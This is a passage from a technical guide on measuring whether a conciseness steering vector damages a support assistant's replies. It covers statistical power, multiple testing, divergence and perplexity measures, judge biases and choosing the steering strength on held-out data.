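In the completeness example, the total variance was 0.25², or 0.0625. Suppose 0.0225 of that came from real differences between messages and 0.04 from random variation between runs. With four runs of each message, the shop needs about 80 messages instead of 155, but each version must generate 320 replies instead of 155. Repeated runs therefore make sense when good test messages are scarce, but not when new ones are easy to get.

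Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against counting several answers to one question as separate items. Treating ten runs of 155 messages as 1,550 items would make the result look far more certain than it is. He also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to reduce noise. This changes the model's behaviour, so the results would no longer reflect the assistant that customers use.

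Different items can also be too similar to count separately. If the shop writes five versions of each customer problem, a vector that removes the return code from one reply will probably remove it from the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the number of items by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between items in the same group. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, which raises the number of messages needed from 155 to about 340.

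*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a model's score varies between tests when items share sources. With 100 mathematics problems from 100 different templates, the standard deviation was 2.7 points. With 100 problems from only ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike than mathematics problems from the same template, and drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation by only about a quarter. These figures describe the scores of single models, but in a steering comparison ρ must describe how similar the changes from steering are among items from the same source, so the developer has to estimate it from a pilot.

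The simplest precaution is to write more customer problems and fewer versions of each. If the test still has several versions of a problem, the tester should keep them together as a group when calculating the error. In a permutation test, for example, all five versions of a problem should get the same random sign.

A judge model adds noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had a judge score some answers twice and found that its inconsistency accounted for only 8% of the variance in the comparisons. Adding prompts would therefore have reduced the noise much more than using a more consistent judge. But scoring answers twice doesn't reveal the judge's fixed biases. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also varied factors such as the judge and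 the wording of its instructions. In his examples, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones. Adding items doesn't reduce the error from these factors, although some of it cancels when the same judge scores both versions of the model.

### Testing many measures at once

The shop's blueprint has nine rows. If steering does no damage, the tests are independent, and the developer tests each row at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0056 here. This keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%, but the completeness test needs about 285 messages instead of 155 for the same power.

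Combining the measures into one test avoids the correction for multiple comparisons but can hide damage. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) retrained models on harmful advice. In a preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, even though two of the seven clearly shifted.

Kübler and colleagues use three tests that combine results across benchmarks. The first pools all the items and works best when damage is spread evenly. The second, max drop, takes the benchmark with the clearest loss and compares that loss with the worst losses in simulations of chance alone. The third, Fisher's method, combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks and is a compromise between the other two. For the 8B model with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the pooled p-value was 0.21, but max drop gave 0.014, mainly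 because of GPQA, where 17 of 21 flips were from right to wrong. This could be real damage to one ability or a fluke among many comparisons, and testing on new questions of the same kind would help show which.

A developer who instead wants to show that steering is acceptable on every row, and who ships the vector only if all nine non-inferiority tests pass, can keep each test at the 5% level. A row with an unacceptable loss has at most a 5% chance of passing its test, so the chance that all nine tests pass despite such a loss is also at most 5%. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) applies the same principle, known as an intersection–union test, to claim that one method beats every alternative.

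A harmless vector will often fail if it must pass every test. With nine independent tests at 80% power each, it passes all nine only 13% of the time (0.8⁹). For an 80% chance of passing them all, each test needs about 97.5% power, which takes roughly twice as many items. The developer can reduce these false failures by requiring a pass only on rows where a loss would matter, but has to choose those rows before seeing the scores.

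## Telling damage from intended change and from scoring errors

A clear difference between the steered and unsteered models may come from damage, from a change the developer intended, or from scoring that works differently for the two models.

### Measures that register almost any change

Some measures compare the steered model directly with the unsteered one, without an answer key or a judge. Nearly any change affects their results.

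One is the divergence between next-token distributions. Both models read the same text, and the tester compares the probabilities they give to each possible next token. The usual formula is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(t) · ln[p(t)/q(t)]

Here p(t) is the unsteered model's probability for token t and q(t) is the steered model's. D is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the shop's assistant has written "Send the kettle back within", and two vectors change the next word like this (the numbers are invented):

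| Next word | Unsteered | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| thirty | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

For vector A, D = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.24. D is the same for vector B. But vector A only makes the assistant more likely to spell out the number, while vector B makes it four times as likely to give the customer a wrong deadline.

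Researchers usually average D over many texts, as *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) does. The average can hide a serious change in a single word. If only the deadline changes in a 60-token reply, the average is 0.004, so the tester should also look at the largest value.

At low steering strength α, D grows with the square of α, so doubling α roughly quadruples D. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this relationship to compare steering directions at equal divergence. It measures D on neutral sentences, a sensible choice because the intended change should have little effect on them. But the result covers only the next token of those sentences, not task prompts or longer replies.

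Perplexity applies to a whole text. The tester feeds the steered model's reply to the unsteered model and computes

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

where T is the number of tokens and p is the unsteered model's probability for each token, given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. Now suppose steering traps the assistant in a loop of "Send it back. Send it back." After a few rounds the unsteered model can predict each token with a probability of about 0.95, and the perplexity of the rest is only 1.05. A helpful reply in unusual words would score much worse.

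For the third measure, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The distance between two replies with lists a and b is

distance = 1 − (a · b)/(|a||b|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point the same way. It is a weak indicator of quality. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had judge models compare pairs of news summaries in both orders. The average similarity was 0.868 for pairs where the judge preferred the same summary both times, and 0.876 for pairs where its choice depended on the order. Similarity therefore barely predicted whether a judge would choose the same summary in both orders.

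A conciseness vector that worked perfectly would move all three measures, because it would make the model write different text.

### A study that added a quality classifier

Steering can change text in a way that a program detects easily but a reader doesn't see. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) used steering to hide a signature in a text that identifies which model wrote it. They added a random vector, with 99.7% of its numbers set to zero, at each step as a model wrote. They then trained a classifier to tell from the text which of two such vectors had been used. For Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier had an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 99.1%, yet the researchers found no obvious artefacts in the text.

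To check that quality had survived, they did not want to rely on perplexity, because repetitive loops often score low and original ideas can score high. They added a classifier trained to sort text into low, medium and high quality, and turned its probabilities into a score:

quality = 0 × P(low) + 0.5 × P(medium) + 1 × P(high)

The table shows scores before and after steering for MMLU and for the perplexity and quality of answers to questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five.

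| Model | Perplexity | Quality | MMLU (one solved example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 8.12 → 17.99 | 0.55 → 0.48 | 74.2% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.92 → 7.26 | 0.65 → 0.75 | 65.9% → 65.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.79 → 5.79 | 0.81 → 0.77 | 58.5% → 57.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.49 → 6.85 | 0.81 → 0.80 | 44.2% → 43.3% |

Ministral's perplexity more than doubled, and it also had the largest fall in quality and the largest loss on MMLU. The researchers read its answers, found no disruption of meaning, and took this as further evidence that perplexity is a poor measure of quality. The other two results suggest that the jump in perplexity was worth investigating, although the match is loose because the MMLU test used one vector and the perplexity and quality figures average over five. Relying on perplexity alone carries the opposite risk, since Llama-3.2-3B's quality score fell slightly while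 its perplexity stayed the same.

These measures are therefore good for flagging possible damage. The developer can compute them for every reply, compare the perplexity and embedding figures with those from a second unsteered run, and read the 20 replies that changed most, along with 20 chosen at random, to judge whether anything got worse.

The quality classifier gives lower scores to text with markdown formatting, whatever the content. Ardoin and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their comparison, since formatting stays the same with and without steering. That may be true of their random vectors, but a conciseness vector might well turn numbered lists into plain sentences, which would raise the quality score even if the replies were no better.

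### The same score should mean the same thing

Psychologists call the missing property measurement invariance. As *WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age* explains in the context of an intelligence test, a test should show differences between people only if they differ in the attribute it measures. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, apply the idea to comparisons over time as well as between groups. For steering, the requirement is

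P(score | quality, steering on) = P(score | quality, steering off)

In words, two equally good answers should have the same chance of any given score, whether or not steering produced them. This adapts a definition quoted by Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. They warn that researchers can't take invariance for granted even between two language models, because developers train them on different data. A steered model and its baseline have the same weights, which removes that particular worry. It leaves others, which a simple model of a score makes clearer:

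score = c + λ · quality + noise

Steering should change the score only by changing the quality of the replies. If a judge gives short replies lower scores, a conciseness vector lowers c, because every reply loses points regardless of its content. If a program fails to read some of the steered model's answers, λ falls, because extra knowledge then raises the score by less.

**A missing answer tag.** Suppose a program that looks for answer tags in written reasoning finds the following on 1,000 questions (again invented):

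| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 700 | 620 |
| Wrong | 290 | 230 |
| No valid tag | 10 | 150 |
| Right, as a share of all questions | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Right, as a share of valid answers | 70.7% | 72.9% |

The first percentage shows a loss of eight points and the second a gain of two. Leaving out the untagged answers doesn't solve the problem, because steering may have removed the tag mostly on hard questions. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) gives an extreme case from cybersecurity testing, in which the score was 100.0% when computed over valid answers and 0.2% when computed over all answers.

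Evaluators can check for this by reporting the share of missing tags separately, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) does, and then recovering as many answers as possible. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), a judge model looks for the chosen letter, and a pattern-matching program is used if that fails. Together they extracted an answer from 99.9% of about 102,000 responses. Such repairs can change a score more than the steering does. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest in linguistic reasoning, reports that better parsing alone raised one model's score from 61.0 to 75.1.

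If some answers remain unreadable, the tester can still report a range for accuracy. For the steered model above, the range is 62% to 77%, depending on how many of the 150 unreadable answers would have been correct. A missing tag is real damage if other software needs it, but it belongs in the row for instruction following.

**Steering can shift a model towards one option letter.** Gao and colleagues built their vectors with particular letters always standing for the same answers, and the vectors favoured those letters. Balancing the letters doesn't fully prevent this. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, randomised which letter stood for the target behaviour in 40 sets of questions. Steering still often worked better towards one letter than the other, and the favoured letter varied between sets.

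On a knowledge test, such a shift might look like this:

| Correct letter | Unsteered, right out of 100 | Steered, right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 84 |
| B | 70 | 62 |
| C | 70 | 62 |
| D | 70 | 62 |
| Average | 70 | 67.5 |

The breakdown by letter shows that the model has started to favour A, whereas the average alone would suggest a small loss of knowledge. The first check is therefore to make this table. The second is to ask every question four times, rotating the options so that each appears once under each letter, and add up each option's logits. If steering adds a fixed amount to the logit of A, every option gains that amount once and the ranking doesn't change. In practice the amount may differ between rotations, so the cancellation is only approximate, but any loss that remains is more likely to be real.

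The unsteered model needs the same checks. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 unsteered models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The models' answers were fairly stable when the researchers reworded the items, but much less so when they reversed the order of the options.

The judge in Zarei and colleagues' study favoured longer summaries. The longer of two summaries won 74% of the comparisons in which the judge chose a winner, although it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. When the researchers held all summaries to about a tenth of the article's length, the figure fell to 57%. Longer summaries may have deserved some of their original advantage, since they have room for more facts.

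Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated the two explanations. He gave five judge models 50 pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the correct verdict was a tie. He measured

length bias = share preferring the longer − share preferring the shorter

The bias was 0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It was close to zero for GPT-4o (−0.04) and slightly towards the shorter answer for Claude Sonnet 4 (−0.12). In 25 further pairs, Soumik cut one answer short, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. So a judge can be biased towards padded answers and still detect an obvious omission.

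The shop can run both checks when it tests the judge on deliberately damaged replies. A suitable judge rates a reply and its padded copy as equal, but prefers a complete reply to one without the return code.

Formatting needs a similar check. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of Soumik's judges chose answers in markdown over the same content in plain prose 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators did so 57% of the time.

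A statistical correction for length is of limited use here. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes a way to remove the effect of length from win rates, but also cites research suggesting that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. The shop's vector shortens nearly every reply, so the correction could hide a real loss of detail as well as remove the judge's bias. Scoring completeness against a list of required points avoids this problem.

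### When conciseness removes detail

Even perfect scoring can't determine whether a missing detail is damage. In the example of the customer whose kettle is too big, the unsteered reply opens with a greeting, restates the problem, explains the return, recommends a smaller kettle and suggests keeping the receipt. A concise reply should drop the greeting and the restatement but must keep the return code. The recommendation is harder to classify, because one customer would welcome it and another would see it as a sales pitch.

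Before the test, the shop should sort the contents of a reply into what the steering is meant to remove, what it must keep, and what it may remove without penalty. Sorting the contents of about 50 unsteered replies this way would reveal most of the disagreements about what belongs in each group. The shop should also decide before the test how much loss it will accept in the second group.

The developer shouldn't make these decisions alone, because they have an interest in the vector passing. Support and warehouse staff know which omissions cause trouble, and whoever is responsible for the returns policy should decide which of its conditions a reply must state. If they disagree about some details, the shop can score completeness twice, once with the disputed details required and once without them. Often both scores will lead to the same decision. If they don't, a small trial can compare how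 many customers have to write in again, a problem both sides would accept as real.

### Comparing with prompting at equal target effect

A developer who finds damage will want to know whether an instruction in the prompt would have done less. The two methods must first shorten the replies by the same amount, because with most methods stronger steering does more harm. Suppose the shop gets these results:

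| Method | Replies shortened by | Loss of completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stay under 60 words | 40% | 0.03 |
| Vector, α = 1 | 25% | 0.02 |
| Vector, α = 2 | 55% | 0.10 |

The instruction shortens replies by 40%, while the vector shortens them by 25% at α = 1 and 55% at α = 2, so comparing their losses at either strength isn't fair. The vector seems slightly safer than the instruction at α = 1 and much worse at α = 2. A straight line between the two settings puts the vector's loss at about 0.06 for a 40% shortening, twice the instruction's loss. Damage may not grow in a straight line, so the developer should then find and test the strength that shortens replies by 40%.

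Yang and colleagues' curves of side effects against target effect allow this kind of comparison across many strengths. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does the reverse, searching for the strength at which steered text is as coherent as prompted text and then comparing how strongly each shows the target trait. This is just as fair with respect to coherence, but equally coherent replies can differ greatly in completeness.

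### Choosing the strength on separate data

The developer also needs separate messages for choosing the steering strength and for measuring the loss it causes. Suppose ten settings all have a true loss of 2 points, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest of ten such errors averages about −1.54, so the setting that looks best will seem to lose only about 0.46 points, although it is no better than the others. Using the same messages for every setting makes the errors more alike, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

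Yang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing strengths on their evaluation prompts may have made their results somewhat optimistic. To avoid this, *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) chooses each method's operating point on held-out data and keeps it fixed for all later tests. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, splits its questions in half for the same reason and keeps both versions of a question in the same half, but 12% to 15% of its test questions had also helped to set the strength. The shop should likewise keep all versions of a customer problem together, or some test messages will repeat problems it used to set the strength.

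### A verdict for the support assistant

Suppose the shop has chosen its steering strength on one set of messages and now tests it on another. It has checked the scoring for the failures above and set its margins in advance. The figures below are invented, and a positive number means that steering made things worse.

| Quality and measure | Margin | Loss, with 90% interval | Verdict | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
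| Knowledge: points lost on 2,000 product questions | 2 | 0.2 (−1.0 to 1.4) | Level | Accept |
| Completeness: fall in the share of required points, 300 messages | 0.03 | 0.08 (0.06 to 0.10) | Beyond the margin | Don't release at this strength |
| Faithfulness: extra unsupported claims per reply, 300 messages | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.08) | Uncertain | Test more messages before release |
| Tone: percentage points fewer replies with a due apology, 200 complaints | 5 | 1 (−2 to 4) | As intended | Accept |

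The interval rules out a loss in the knowledge score as large as the margin, though the score may still have changed. The shop had decided beforehand that replies could drop greetings and small talk as long as they kept apologies. Raters found the steered replies plainer, but that was part of the purpose, so it doesn't count against them.

The shop needs more data on faithfulness because the interval extends past the margin. About 620 messages would give an 80% chance of a clear pass if steering causes no extra unsupported claims, but the shop would need about 3,900 for the same chance if the true increase is 0.03.

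The loss of completeness already rules out this setting, so it makes little sense to run that test yet. The developer should first read the incomplete replies to see which points are missing, then try a lower strength, or the 60-word instruction if it shortens replies enough. After either change, the shop would have to measure all four qualities again, including knowledge, on messages it hasn't used to choose the setting.
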